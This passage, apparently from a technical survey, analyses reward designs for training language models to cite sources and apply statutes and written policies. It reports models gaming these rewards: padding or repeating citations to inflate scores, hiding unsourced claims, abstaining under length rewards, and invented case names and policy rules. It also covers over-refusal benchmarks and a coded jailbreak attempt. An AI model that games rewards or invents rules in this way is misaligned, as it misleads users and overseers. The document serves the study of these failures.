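F = 2rp / (r + p)

with F = 0 if both are 0. The citation reward is 0.6 times the average F plus 0.4 times V.

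Suppose the shop's assistant answers the kettle customer with four claims. It cites one made-up identifier and one real passage that doesn't support the claim it's cited for.

| Claim | Source cited | r | p | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty goods qualify for a refund with a receipt | Refund clause | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refunds close after 14 days | Made-up identifier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The shop pays for return postage | Clause on delivery times | 0 | 0 | 0 |
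| Here is what to do next | None needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average F is 0.5 and two of the three identifiers are real, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.57. (This assumes that the grader sees no text for the made-up identifier.) The assistant could raise its reward in several ways:

| Change to the answer | Citation reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Apologise instead and cite nothing | 0.60 |
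| Keep the 14-day claim but drop its identifier | 0.70 |
| Keep the 14-day claim and cite the delivery clause for it | 0.70 |
| Remove the 14-day claim | 0.80 |
| Remove both unsupported claims | 1.00 |

The best change is to remove the unsourced 14-day claim, which is also what a developer would want. But if none of the sampled answers removes it, training will reinforce the ones that hide its lack of a source. The apology also scores higher than the original answer, so the rubrics have to offset that advantage.

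An invented rule is even less likely to be penalised when it appears in an otherwise true sentence. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted this reward for their own model. They instruct their grader to rate a claim as fully supported if the source backs most of its information, and as partially supported if a small part is missing from the source or contradicts it. "Faulty goods qualify for a refund with a receipt within 14 days", with a citation of the refund clause, should therefore get partial support, for an F of 0.67, but a lenient grader could give it full marks.

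The relevance check adds little. A passage that supports a claim even partly is almost certain to be relevant, so the check mainly raises the score for partial support from 0.5 to 0.67. The grader also reads all the passages cited for a claim together, so several useless citations can go unpenalized if they appear alongside one good source.

### Did the citation reward do the work?

DR Tulu's citations improved greatly during training. The table shows results on 100 questions about scientific literature. Citation precision is roughly the share of citations that support their claims, citation recall is roughly the share of claims with adequate citations, and coverage scores how well answers include the points in the test's rubrics. Zhu, Wei and colleagues measured the two intermediate versions.

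| Version | Citation precision | Citation recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 53.7 | 40.3 | 42.8 |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 65.3 | 51.6 | 81.4 |
| After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning | 90.6 | 76.1 | 84.8 |
| After 1,900 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 | 89.6 |
| Final model, 4,000 steps | 90.5 | 71.6 | 92.4 |

Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after 650 steps because it had stopped improving results and its many calls to the grader greatly slowed training. They switched it back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000 because citation quality had dropped.

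They also trained two copies of the model from step 650 to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without. The copy without the reward did slightly better on average across four benchmarks, 61.2 against 60.6. On the scientific questions, where citation precision and recall make up half the score, the copies scored 86.7 and 86.4.

Shao and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the rubrics, which is a fair reading of the results for overall quality after step 650. But both copies had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the comparison can't show whether the model would have learned to cite well without it. Most plausibly, the model learned early in training to cite well, continued for a while without the reward, and then slowly got somewhat worse at it as training improved coverage. The small declines between 1,000 and 1,900 steps fit this explanation,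 though on 100 questions they could also be noise.

Some of what a model learns early may be how to format citations. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a project to train models for peer review, rewarded models for matching each citation to the reference list and numbering references in order. The average citation reward rose from −0.93 to 0.82 in the first 100 steps and then settled at about 0.78, which a model can achieve without reading its sources more carefully.

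DEEPRUBRIC doesn't isolate the effect of the citation reward, because all its comparisons keep that reward and change only the rubrics. Over 140 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's citation precision rose from 83.9 to 91.5 and its citation recall from 61.4 to 72.2. Zhu, Wei and colleagues did find that rubrics alone can catch false claims. They altered three to five facts in each of 750 reports and scored both versions. Rubrics tied to specific documents gave the original the higher score about 94% of the time, compared with 87% for rubrics written after a search on the question. Rubrics like these could lower the reward for a false deadline whether or not the model cited a source for it.

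### Requiring a chain of evidence

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, use citations to check how a model reached a short answer. Their questions have several linked clues. For example, a question might ask for a bridge whose designer studied under the architect of a certain town hall. A model can sometimes guess the bridge from the last clue and ignore the rest. A reward for the final answer alone would reinforce the guess.

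Their method, citation-aware rubric rewards or CaRR, turns each clue into a statement with blanks for the names the model has to find. A language model then makes three checks:

- **Identification:** the response must name everyone and everything in the clue, here the architect and the designer.
- **Citation:** the web pages that the response cites must fully support the completed statement.
- **Connection:** the supported statement must link to the final answer, directly or through other supported statements that share a name with it. This stops the model from finding a real architect and pupil who have nothing to do with the bridge.

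If E is the share of clues that pass all three checks and E_max is the highest share in the group, a right answer earns

R = 0.7 + 0.3 · E/E_max

and a wrong answer earns 0, however good its citations are. For example, if a right answer passes four clues out of ten and the best response in its group passes eight, it earns 0.85.

E can affect training more than its weight of 0.3 suggests, because GRPO can cancel the weight, just as it cancels the size of a penalty on questions the model can't answer. When every response in a group is right, the advantages depend only on how the responses differ in E, so the whole update goes towards better evidence.

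Zhang, Lv and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 2,234 questions. These are average accuracies on four difficult search benchmarks, first with the 64,000-token limit used in training and then with twice as much room:

| Training | 4B, 64k | 4B, 128k | 30B, 64k | 30B, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 22.8% | 30.3% | 29.3% | 37.6% |
| Plus reward for the final answer | 27.8% | 28.7% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
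| Plus CaRR | 32.8% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 43.0% |

With the longer limit, rewarding only the final answer left both models slightly worse than before reinforcement learning. They had learned to take shortcuts, and made fewer searches as training went on. With CaRR, the number of searches and other tool calls fell at first and then kept rising. The extra calls make each answer more expensive, but here they also made the answers more accurate.

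The 30B model's evidence improved too. On questions that every version answered correctly, which had about ten clues each, an average of 5.2 clues passed all three checks with CaRR, compared with 4.0 with the final-answer reward. About half the clues behind a correct answer still lacked a complete chain of cited evidence.

The citation check's contribution is also unclear. With the 4B model, removing the connection check lowered average accuracy from 36.6% to 31.9%, and removing the identification check lowered it to 34.3%. Zhang, Lv and colleagues didn't report a version without the citation check, so making the model solve every clue could account for much of the gain.

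Another variant rewarded evidence even when the final answer was wrong. Its accuracy was 27.1%, down from 30.3% before reinforcement learning. In a group with few right answers, a well-documented wrong answer can score above average, and training then makes such answers more likely. The same could happen to a refund assistant trained with a citation reward, since a wrong refusal can still have plenty of citations.

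Of these rewards, the connection check comes closest to testing for misapplied rules. If the assistant refused to refund a kettle because of the 14-day limit on software downloads, a chain of evidence would need a link between kettles and software. But the method depends on artificial questions that spell out their clues, and a customer's question rarely lists the conditions of the rule that applies. CaRR also pools the text of all the cited pages before judging support, so it can't detect a citation attached to the wrong claim.

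### Paying for more citations

A reward for well-supported claims can encourage a model to cite too much. DR Tulu's formula counts each identifier once when it calculates V, so repeating a real citation doesn't dilute a fake one. Adding supported claims or sentences that need no citation still raises the average F. Four more lines like "Here is what to do next" would lift the kettle answer from 0.57 to 0.72.

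Shao and colleagues warn that a model could also copy retrieved text word for word to raise its citation precision. They rely on the rubrics to discourage this. During training, a language model compares sampled answers and writes new rubrics that penalize bad behavior it finds in them.

One sample report from Shao and colleagues, about a gene variant linked to migraine, contains 39 citations of only 14 sources. It cites one web page for the statement that variant catalogues emphasise the need for laboratory tests, although the page's title mentions only a count of disease-causing variants. On the scientific questions, the final model averaged 36 citations per answer. Relative to length, that is about 50% more than OpenAI's Deep Research. Shao and colleagues don't give the average from before reinforcement learning, so the citation reward may not be responsible.

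DEEPRUBRIC's version of the reward gives a small bonus for each distinct valid citation, up to six, and another for spreading citations through the text. It discounts citations on very short fragments. These bonuses may suit a long report, but they work badly for a refund question. A correct answer that needs only one clause can score no more than about 0.8 on this part of the reward, and the assistant could gain by citing five clauses the customer doesn't need. The effect on the total reward is tiny, although GRPO can magnify small differences when the answers are otherwise equally good.

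People compared 30 pairs of reports and preferred DEEPRUBRIC's citations in 11, DR Tulu's in 7, and neither in 12. The difference is too small to show that the extra checks helped.

CaRR reads at most 20 cited pages. This limits how much a model can gain by citing everything it has opened, but doesn't penalise a response that cites 20 pages when three would be enough.

A better remedy is to penalize unnecessary citations. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) shows that this kind of penalty can have a large effect, though it studied calls to chemistry software instead of citations. When the reward counted only how many of the necessary calls a model made, the model made 18.3 calls per question where about three were needed, and in 97% of cases it used up its allowance without answering. When the reward also counted precision, the model made about three calls and always answered. *Eat Your Precision*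 (2026) proposes the same correction for rubric rewards, combining coverage with the share of the answer's content that is both correct and necessary. For citations, the grader would have to judge separately whether the claim needed each source.

### Real sources, wrong use

Nonexistent sources are the easiest part of the problem to solve. If the model can cite only from a list of retrieved documents, a program can reject any other citation, so no training is needed. The model can still fail to find the right document, choose the wrong one or misread it.

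Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, measured the first two of these. They took passages from computer science papers, hid a citation in each, and trained Qwen3-4B to search for the paper that the passage had cited. The model could only select a paper it had retrieved. It earned 1 for the right paper and 0 otherwise, so the choice of source was the entire task. These are the results on 299 new passages, averaged over three runs:

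| | Right paper | Never retrieved it | Retrieved it but didn't select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4% | 41.4% | 9.3% |
| After training | 59.8% | 31.9% | 8.4% |

Every selected paper existed, but the trained model failed to give the original citation 40% of the time. Some of these failures were runs that ended without a choice, and some of the papers chosen instead may have supported the passage just as well. Most of the improvement came from better searching, and the model became only slightly better at recognising the right paper once it had found it. Choi and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained model and several others, but not with a copy fine-tuned on examples of successful searches, which might have done equally well.

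ATTRICITE doesn't test whether the selected paper supports the passage, and even a citation reward that does test support can reinforce a wrong rule. For example, the assistant might retrieve an old version of the shop's policy, or another shop's policy, that does have a 14-day limit. DR Tulu's formula would give this citation full marks because the identifier is real and the text supports the claim. To catch the error, the grader would need information about which document governs the refund.

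A correct answer can also be hard to cite. The shop's policy sets no deadline, but it has no sentence stating that there isn't one. If the assistant tells the customer there is no time limit and cites the refund clause, the grader may find no supporting passage and give the statement 0, while an answer citing the 14-day limit from the other shop's website scores 1.

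## Training experiments: penalising invented statutes and cases

Statutes are easier to check than most sources because an ordinary program can look them up, so a penalty for invented rules should be most likely to work here. In experiments so far, the penalty seems to remove some invented statutes, but there is little evidence that it helps a model choose the law that fits the case.

### Looking up each statute

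The most direct test comes from *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, a study at Zhejiang University and Alibaba. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to analyse Chinese court cases, and one of their rewards is the statute lookup described earlier, which works in four steps:

1. A program or a language model finds every citation in the model's reasoning. It extracts the statute's name, its number and the wording the model gives for it.
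2. A second program measures how close that wording is in meaning to each statute in a reference database.
3. The program takes the closest real statute as the one the model meant.
4. The citation counts as genuine only if the number is the same, the name is on a list of accepted names for that statute, and the model's wording appears word for word in the official text.

The reward is the share of citations that are real, or 0 if the model cites nothing. The search is based on wording because models often get the gist of a statute right even when they get its details wrong.

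The word-for-word test catches a 30-day limit misquoted as 14 days, but it also fails a faithful paraphrase and passes an incomplete quotation. If a law says "returns close after 14 days unless the goods are faulty", a model could quote only "returns close after 14 days", earn full marks and refuse a refund on a faulty kettle.

If an answer without citations scores 0, a model can't raise its reward by dropping every reference. But it can still cite one real statute and state a doubtful rule without a reference.

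### Keeping the reward on throughout training

To see whether a model would exploit this reward, the researchers started with a Qwen3-8B model that they had already fine-tuned on court cases and trained it further in two separate runs. The statute reward stayed on throughout one run, while a scheduler could switch it off in the other. Both runs also used the study's main rewards, which score the model's final answers.

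In this table, "right law" measures how well the model's statutes match those that apply to the case. It is an F1 score, which falls if the model leaves out a statute that applies or adds one that doesn't.

| Training | Right law | Statute reward | Citations per answer | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.667 | 0.542 | 3.18 | 1.21 |
| Statute reward always on | 0.669 | 0.934 | 12.46 | 4.87 |
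| Statute reward with scheduler | 0.681 | 0.761 | 4.27 | 1.48 |

With the reward always on, the share of genuine citations rose from 54% to 93%, but the model became hardly any better at finding the right law. Citations per answer and mentions of each relevant statute both rose about fourfold, so the model had mostly learned to keep repeating the same few provisions, which lowered the share of fake citations.

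The fine-tuned model cited about 1.5 fake statutes per answer (46% of 3.18), and the model with the reward always on cited about 0.8 (7% of 12.46). These are rough estimates because they come from multiplying averages, but they suggest that the reward removed nearly half of the invented statutes. Even if it had removed none, the extra citations alone would have raised the score to 0.88, so padding accounts for most of the rise.

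The main rewards probably explain why the model repeated relevant statutes instead of adding irrelevant ones. An irrelevant statute lowers an F1 score over a set of statutes, but a repeated one doesn't change it. The researchers don't report trying a version that counts each statute once.

### Retiring the reward and rolling back

Their remedy is the scheduler, LABPO (lifecycle-aware backtrackable policy optimisation), which treats the statute reward as a temporary aid. The full system has six such aids. Two check the output's layout, and the others check citation format, formality of language, whether the statutes are genuine, and whether they support the conclusion.

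Only one aid is on at a time, alongside the main rewards. Every 100 training steps, the software tests the model on separate cases and records its main score. Each aid stays on for at least four tests. After that, the software retires the aid once the best score has risen by less than 0.0005 over the last four tests. It then restores the model and the rest of the training state to the best version from the period when that aid was on, and switches on the next aid. After the sixth aid is retired, training continues with the main rewards alone.

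This limits reward hacking because the main score tends to stop improving once the model is only learning to repeat itself, and the rollback discards those steps. LABPO does not detect padding directly. If two versions of the model tie for the best score, the software keeps the later one, whose answers may well contain more padding. In the experiment above, citations per answer still rose by a third. By the same rough calculation, about half of the rise in the statute reward came from the extra citations, and the model still cited about 1.0 fake statutes per answer, slightly more than with the reward always on.

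The wider benefit of the scheduler is modest. These are scores on the full benchmark of 3,462 Chinese cases, averaged over tasks that include choosing statutes, predicting sentences and deciding civil claims:

| Training after fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 |
| Main rewards only | 0.7684 |
| Main rewards and all six aids at once | 0.7671 |
| Aids retired one by one, without rollback | 0.7718 |
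| Aids retired one by one, with rollback | 0.7786 |

The differences among the first three rows are too small to mean much. When the researchers tried the aids in five different orders, starting from the original Qwen3-8B, the scores varied by 0.006. The full scheme beat the main rewards alone by a larger margin, 0.010, but some of that may come from picking the best version during training, which a developer could do in any training run. The repeated steps can also increase the amount of training by up to 80%.

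LABPO depends on a main score that the model can't easily inflate. Court records provide one, because they show which statutes the judges applied. A shop that wanted to train its assistant this way would have to write its own refund cases and decide the right answer to each.

### Paying for citations without checking them

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question, without checking the model's citations. The reward was a weighted sum of three features of the answer: the number of citations (weight 1), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length (0.3). They measured each feature in standard deviations from the original model's average, capped at 3.

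This reward contained no hallucination penalty. It did not depend on whether a cited case existed or whether the answer was right. The experiment is therefore evidence about paying for the appearance of legal writing, and a penalty for invented cases might have had quite different effects. These are the results on 320 questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
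| Gave a "yes" or "no" in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when it gave one | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell sharply because the model mostly stopped giving verdicts. When it did give one, it was right slightly more often than before, but this comparison rests on only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the model gave only five verdicts, and one was right.

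Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, but many answers may simply have been cut off before the verdict. The software limited answers to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) in both training and testing, and the prompt asked for the verdict at the end. The average answer grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, and to exactly 256 at the finish. Longer answers earned a higher length reward up to about 308 words, far more than would fit within the limit.

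The two researchers say they can't yet separate the effects of truncation from a learned reluctance to commit, and that testing the trained model with a higher length limit would do so. Truncation seems the likelier cause of most of the collapse. The researchers prove that never giving a verdict is an optimal strategy under their reward, but the proof relies mainly on a long text scoring the same with or without a verdict, which gives the model no reason to leave the verdict out. Only the length limit gives it a reason, because the words of the verdict take up space that could earn more reward.

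They propose several fixes, none of which they tested:

- **Reward correct verdicts.** A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 under the original reward and a typical long answer late in training about 1.0, so a short correct answer could compete only if correctness were worth more than about 2 points.
- **Penalise a missing verdict.** They estimate that a penalty of 0.5 would be enough.
- **Make room for the verdict.** The prompt could ask for it first, and the length reward could stop rising before the answer reaches the limit.
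- **Count only verified citations.** A citation would earn reward only if it appeared in a database of real cases.

Rewarding correct verdicts might not be enough by itself to keep the model answering. The correctness measure uses the same three values as TruthRL, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is right more than half the time. The original model was right 55.6% of the time when it answered, so its incentive to answer would be small. It answered 19 of 20 questions on one of the 16 tasks and got only four right, and the new reward would favour abstaining on that task. The penalty for a missing verdict would help counter this.

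Rewarding the model for each verified citation would remove the reward for inventing cases, but it would also reward citing any real case, relevant or not. Because this reward adds up citations instead of averaging them, it would encourage padding even more directly than the statute lookup did.

### Plausible names for cases

Sahoo and Shenk also examined the case names the trained model produced. On the 84 questions, their software found 12 mentions of 8 different names, compared with two names before training. All 12 passed an automatic plausibility check. For a bare case name, this check requires only that each party's name has at least three letters. For a full reference, it checks that the volume, page and year fall within a sensible range.

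Passing such a check is almost no evidence that a case exists. The name *Boxx v. Long* appeared five times, which the two researchers interpreted as a memorised pattern. *Bowers v. Hardy* resembles *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a real US Supreme Court decision. *Shoe v. Washington* is probably the real case *International Shoe v. Washington*, shortened because their software kept only one word of each party's name.

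They did not look up the names in a case database, so the audit does not measure how often cases were invented. The average plausibility score after training was low, at 0.107, because any answer without a recognisable citation scored 0. The low score therefore does not show that few of the citations were genuine.

### Language models as judges of legal reasoning

A lookup can't tell whether a statute is relevant, so other teams have asked a language model to judge the reasoning as a whole. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, did this while training a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions from Chinese legal exams. Their reward is

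R = 0.9 · accuracy + 0.1 · format + 0.1 · legal validity

where accuracy and format are 0 or 1 and legal validity is 0, 1 or 2. The judge is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It compares the model's reasoning with the expected answer and looks for accurate article numbers and wording, full names of laws, an analysis of every option, and a proper path from rule to facts to conclusion.

The small weight on legal validity is less limiting than it looks, because GRPO can cancel the weight when answers score equally on everything else, as it could with the evidence score in CaRR.

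The judge's knowledge is a bigger problem. It has the expected answer, but Cai, Zhao and colleagues describe no database for looking up statutes, so it has to recognise correct wording from memory. On its own, the same model scored only 29.9% on the exam benchmark they built. It could probably spot a missing option or a conclusion that contradicts the expected answer, but a plausible article with the wrong number would be much harder to catch.

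Adding the legal score made the model's accuracy in choosing exam answers rise faster and further than it did with accuracy and format rewards alone. The team did not measure whether the model cited fewer invented statutes, and they list not having evaluated its step-by-step reasoning as a limitation.

A stronger judge can apparently score answers quite well from memory. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to score legal answers from 0 to 1 on their treatment of the parties, the facts, the statutes and the decision. They gave it no expected answer and told it to watch for fabricated content. They used the scores to choose among answers from five models. On a test of naming the statutory articles that apply, the average answer had an F1 score of 53.4. The F1 score was 65.7 when they chose answers by the judge's score for parties, and 79.5 when they chose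 by its score for statutes.

So the judge could tell, to some extent, which articles apply. The test doesn't show whether it can detect an invented article, because an answer that cites the wrong real article also loses marks.

### Separate rewards for reciting and applying a statute

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LegalOne*, treat knowing a statute and applying it as different skills. The first two of their five reinforcement learning stages deal with statutes directly.

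In the first, the model receives the name of a statute or the number of an article and has to recite the text. The reward is ROUGE, which measures how much wording the recitation shares with the original. ROUGE gives all words about equal weight, which makes it a poor measure for rules. If the model recites a 40-word provision but gives the deadline as "14" instead of "30", it still matches 39 of the 40 words, so the reward barely drops.

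In the second stage, the model reads the facts of a case and lists every provision that applies. The reward is an F1 score against the correct list, so it penalises irrelevant statutes as well as missing ones. A provision counts as correct if its ROUGE score against the official text exceeds 0.5, so quite serious misquotations can still pass. Later stages reward accurate predictions of a case's outcome. For example, a predicted prison term earns the full reward if it is within 10% of the court's.

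This suits the problem better than an existence check because the second reward depends on the facts. There is little evidence for it, though. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 56.4% to 62.4% on JEC-QA, a set of Chinese bar exam questions, but Li and colleagues did not test the stages separately.

### Turning the law into a program

*Closing the Loop* proposes a grader that would run the law as a computer program. A language model would translate statutes into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for legislation. A small, separate checking program would then grade the translation.

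A rule in Catala has a condition, a conclusion and a list of exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, its result replaces the conclusion. If two apply, the program reports a conflict. If none apply, the conclusion holds when the condition is true, and the program reports a gap when the condition is false.

The shop's policy could have this rule:

- Condition: the goods are faulty and the customer has a receipt.
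- Conclusion: the shop gives a refund.
- Exception: if the item is a software download bought more than 14 days ago, the shop gives no refund.

The exception doesn't apply to a kettle bought three weeks ago, so the buyer gets a refund. The program can't apply the software limit to a kettle unless someone enters it as software.

The proposed reward gives a translation full marks if it is a valid program that passes a set of tests, partial credit if it is valid but fails them, and nothing if it is invalid. The tests come from worked examples in legal commentaries. The checker can also use a solver to search for any input that breaks a stated constraint, such as one that makes a tax bill negative. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the constraint holds in every case.

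This guarantees only that the result follows from the program. If the language model writes a 14-day limit for all goods into the program, the checker will confirm that the kettle customer gets nothing. *Closing the Loop* calls this the specification gap and relies on worked examples, automatically generated tests and human review to narrow it. Its example about German deadlines includes the constraint that a deadline never falls before the event that triggers it. A program that sets every deadline a day late satisfies this constraint, so catching the error would require a worked example.

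For the same reason, its description of the checker as a "perfect reward signal" is too strong. A model could learn to write programs that give the right results on the worked examples but wrong results on other cases.

Vague terms are also hard to check. If a park bans vehicles, someone has to decide whether a motorised scooter counts, and the checker can confirm only that the model raises this question at the right point in its analysis. In an example from US constitutional law, the model must rate five factors as supporting, opposing or neutral and give a reason for each. The checker detects missing factors but doesn't test whether the reasons are good.

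*Closing the Loop* argues that precedent settles such questions, so more of the law becomes checkable over time. That may be true of statutes that are often litigated, but a new company policy has no precedents.

Nobody has trained a model this way yet. In an experiment cited in the article, GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, and 88.8% of the results had valid syntax. Valid syntax is the lowest of the proposed standards, and it doesn't show that the programs state the law correctly.

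### Does checking that a rule exists improve its application?

The table compares the main designs on the five ways of getting a rule wrong.

| Failure | Statute lookup | Language model judge | List of provisions that apply | Formal program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule does not exist | Yes | If the judge knows the law | Yes | If a worked example exposes it |
| The model misquotes the rule | Yes, except for omissions | If the judge knows the wording | Only large errors | If a worked example exposes it |
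| The rule does not support the claim | No | Often | If the rule is irrelevant to the case | Yes |
| The model misapplies the rule | No | Sometimes | If it chose the wrong rule | Yes, where the conditions are precise |
| The model applies a rule without stating it | No | If the outcome is wrong | No | Yes |

The lookup and the formal program are nearly complementary. The lookup compares the model's words with an official text but ignores the facts of the case, while the program applies rules to those facts but can't verify that the rules are real.

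There is no good evidence so far that the lookup makes a model better at applying the law. In the statute experiment, the lookup probably removed nearly half of the invented statutes, but the score for the right law rose by only 0.002. The scheduled version gained 0.014, but the researchers did not report a run with the main rewards alone on the same cases, so the gain may have nothing to do with checking statutes. The earlier fine-tuning, which used examples showing which statutes belonged to which facts, raised Qwen3-8B's score for the right law far more, from 0.315 to 0.667 on the full benchmark.

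A lookup also cannot detect a rule the model overlooks. In one case from the same study, a man sold petrol without a licence and then turned himself in. DeepSeek-R1 cited the articles on illegal business operations and voluntary surrender, which are real and apply. But it missed the articles on probation and predicted 18 months in prison, whereas the correct judgment was eight months with a year's probation.

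Rewarding the right outcome doesn't solve this either. Cai, Dai and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 Chinese civil cases about harm and compensation, and a language model scored each part of its analysis out of 100:

| Training | Statutes | Final judgment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 26.5 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Then a reward for the right final answer | 37.9 | 37.6 |
| Then a learned reward for sound reasoning | 39.6 | 38.5 |

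The differences among the last three rows are small, but every trained version in the table reached better judgments than the original model and scored lower on the statutes supporting them. The learned reward, which favours reasoning that is complete, correct and in the right order, only restored the statute score to its level after fine-tuning.

The result was different when the statute was itself the answer. On the test of naming the articles that apply, fine-tuning gave an F1 score of 75.5. Adding a reward for right answers raised that score to 80.5, while the learned reward in that experiment, which covered statutes along with parties, facts and decisions, raised it from 75.5 to 78.6.

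The statute study contains one hint that checking whether statutes support the conclusion helps after checking whether they exist has stopped helping. When the lookup reward no longer improved the main score, LABPO replaced it with a reward for statutes that support the conclusion, as judged by Gemini 3 Pro. The score then started rising again and passed its previous peak. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, because the main rewards were on throughout and the study shows no run that continued without the new reward.

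## Training experiments: teaching models to reason from a written policy

A statute lookup works because the law is public. Companies also write their own rules for what a model may do, and some train the model on the text of those rules so it can reason from them before it answers. Unlike a lookup, this reasoning can apply a rule to the facts of a request. But the model can also invent a rule in its reasoning and leave it out of the answer, where most graders would look for it.

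### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI developed the original version of this training for its o-series reasoning models, starting with o1. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company's announcement, contrasts it with older methods that use written rules only to label example answers. Under those methods, the model never sees the rules and has to infer them from the examples. Deliberative alignment trains the model on the rules themselves, in five steps:

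1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The model receives prompts that raise safety questions, with the relevant part of the written policy placed in front of each. It writes out its reasoning, which refers to the policy, and then an answer.
3. A grader that can see the policy scores these examples, and the software discards the poor ones.
4. The software deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the rest, so the model learns to produce the same reasoning without the text in view.
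5. Reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning further, with rewards from the same grader, which still has the policy.

Nobody has to write or label the reasoning by hand. After the fourth step, however, the model has to recall the rules from memory. The abstract of the accompanying paper, *Deliberative Alignment* by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), describes a model that learns to "explicitly recall" its specifications before answering. The model therefore doesn't need to process a long document with every request, but it may have learned a rule only partly, as with any other fact.

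### How a half-remembered rule becomes an invented one

Suppose the shop trained its assistant this way. With the refund policy in its context, the assistant would reason that the 14-day limit covers software downloads and that a kettle isn't software. Fine-tuning on such examples teaches it to write "the policy says" followed by a plausible clause. If it learns the 14-day limit but not that it applies only to software, it will state a general 14-day limit just as fluently.

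Fine-tuning does little to prevent this. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) calls the technique context distillation and observes that this kind of training weights the rules and the analysis after them equally. Within a rule, the decisive word also gets no more weight than any other. If the model gives the word "software" a probability of 60% in a 300-word reasoning text, that word adds about 0.5 to the training loss, or less than 0.002 when averaged over the whole text. The phrase "the policy says" appears in nearly every example, while a particular exception may appear in only a few. The model should therefore learn to cite rules before it learns the rules themselves.

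Reinforcement learning that grades only the final answer can correct a misremembered rule only when the rule leads to a wrong answer. Suppose a customer returns a kettle after ten days, and the assistant misremembers the policy as a 14-day limit on all goods. It correctly grants the refund and gets full marks, so training reinforces the invented limit along with the rest of the reasoning. The mistake shows up only when the false rule and the real one lead to different answers, such as when another customer returns a kettle after three weeks. The training prompts would have to include such cases to catch it earlier.

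The grader may also misread the policy in the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Deliberative Alignment* objects that the training uses a model to judge a model's outputs without human feedback, so an early mistake can become entrenched and grow. People check the results afterwards, but they may not notice a false rule behind a reasonable answer. A grader that is given the policy can catch a misquotation more easily than one without it, so the objection is stronger for vague rules than for a plain 14-day limit.

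An example from OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to check the rules a model recalls. A user asks o1, in a letter-substitution code, how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic site so that the police can't find him. The model decodes the message, writes "Let's check the policy", and concludes that it must refuse because the request seeks help with wrongdoing. The refusal seems right, but the policy is internal and the published reasoning is abridged, so readers can't tell whether the model recalled an actual clause or made up a plausible one.

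### What OpenAI measured

The announcement's main results cover resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and over-refusal on XSTest. XSTest contains harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and similar prompts that really are unsafe. OpenAI found that o1 balanced refusing harmful requests and allowing harmless ones better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did. This is evidence against the worry that a model trained on safety rules will simply refuse more. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because o1 also reasoned before answering and the other three models didn't.

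The announcement gives no figure for how accurately o1 recalled the rules, and neither test measures it. A model that refuses a bomb-making request because of an invented clause scores as well as one that cites the real clause. XSTest counts refusals of harmless prompts, but it supplies no written policy and doesn't record why the model refused. Fewer refusals could mean that the model invents fewer prohibitions, or only that it has become better at distinguishing killing a computer process from killing a person.

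OR-Bench, a much larger collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, has the same limitation. Developers have also started to train on it, which makes it less useful as an independent test of their models.

Later methods have also done well on these measures. *PolicyAlign* (2026) trains models by self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own behaviour under a safety policy. The trained model complied with 88.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while most other trained models in the comparison became less likely to comply. The study takes this as a sign that the model had grasped the policy's intent. That is plausible, but the compliance rate doesn't measure whether the model would state the policy correctly.

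### SpecAlign: learning from pairs of answers

In *Specalign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) automatically turn OpenAI's public Model Spec into training data. They draw ten smaller specifications from it, each with 8 to 13 rules ranked in case they conflict. For each specification, one language model plans an attack, a second writes a question meant to provoke a violation, and a third tries to answer within the rules. This runs for up to five rounds. When a judge finds a violation, the software saves the bad answer and asks the model being trained to answer the same question with the rules in view.

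The result is a question with a preferred and a rejected answer. Wang, Huang and colleagues train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one and needs no grader during training. They also mix in ordinary instruction-following examples. Each specification needed only 277 to 720 pairs.

In this table, rule compliance is a score from 0 to 1, averaged over the ten specifications. The last column shows the over-refusal rate on XSTest before training and its range across the ten trained versions.

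| Model | Rule compliance | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 → 0.80 | 27.8% → 25.1% to 28.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 → 0.93 | 50.9% → 30.5% to 35.6% |
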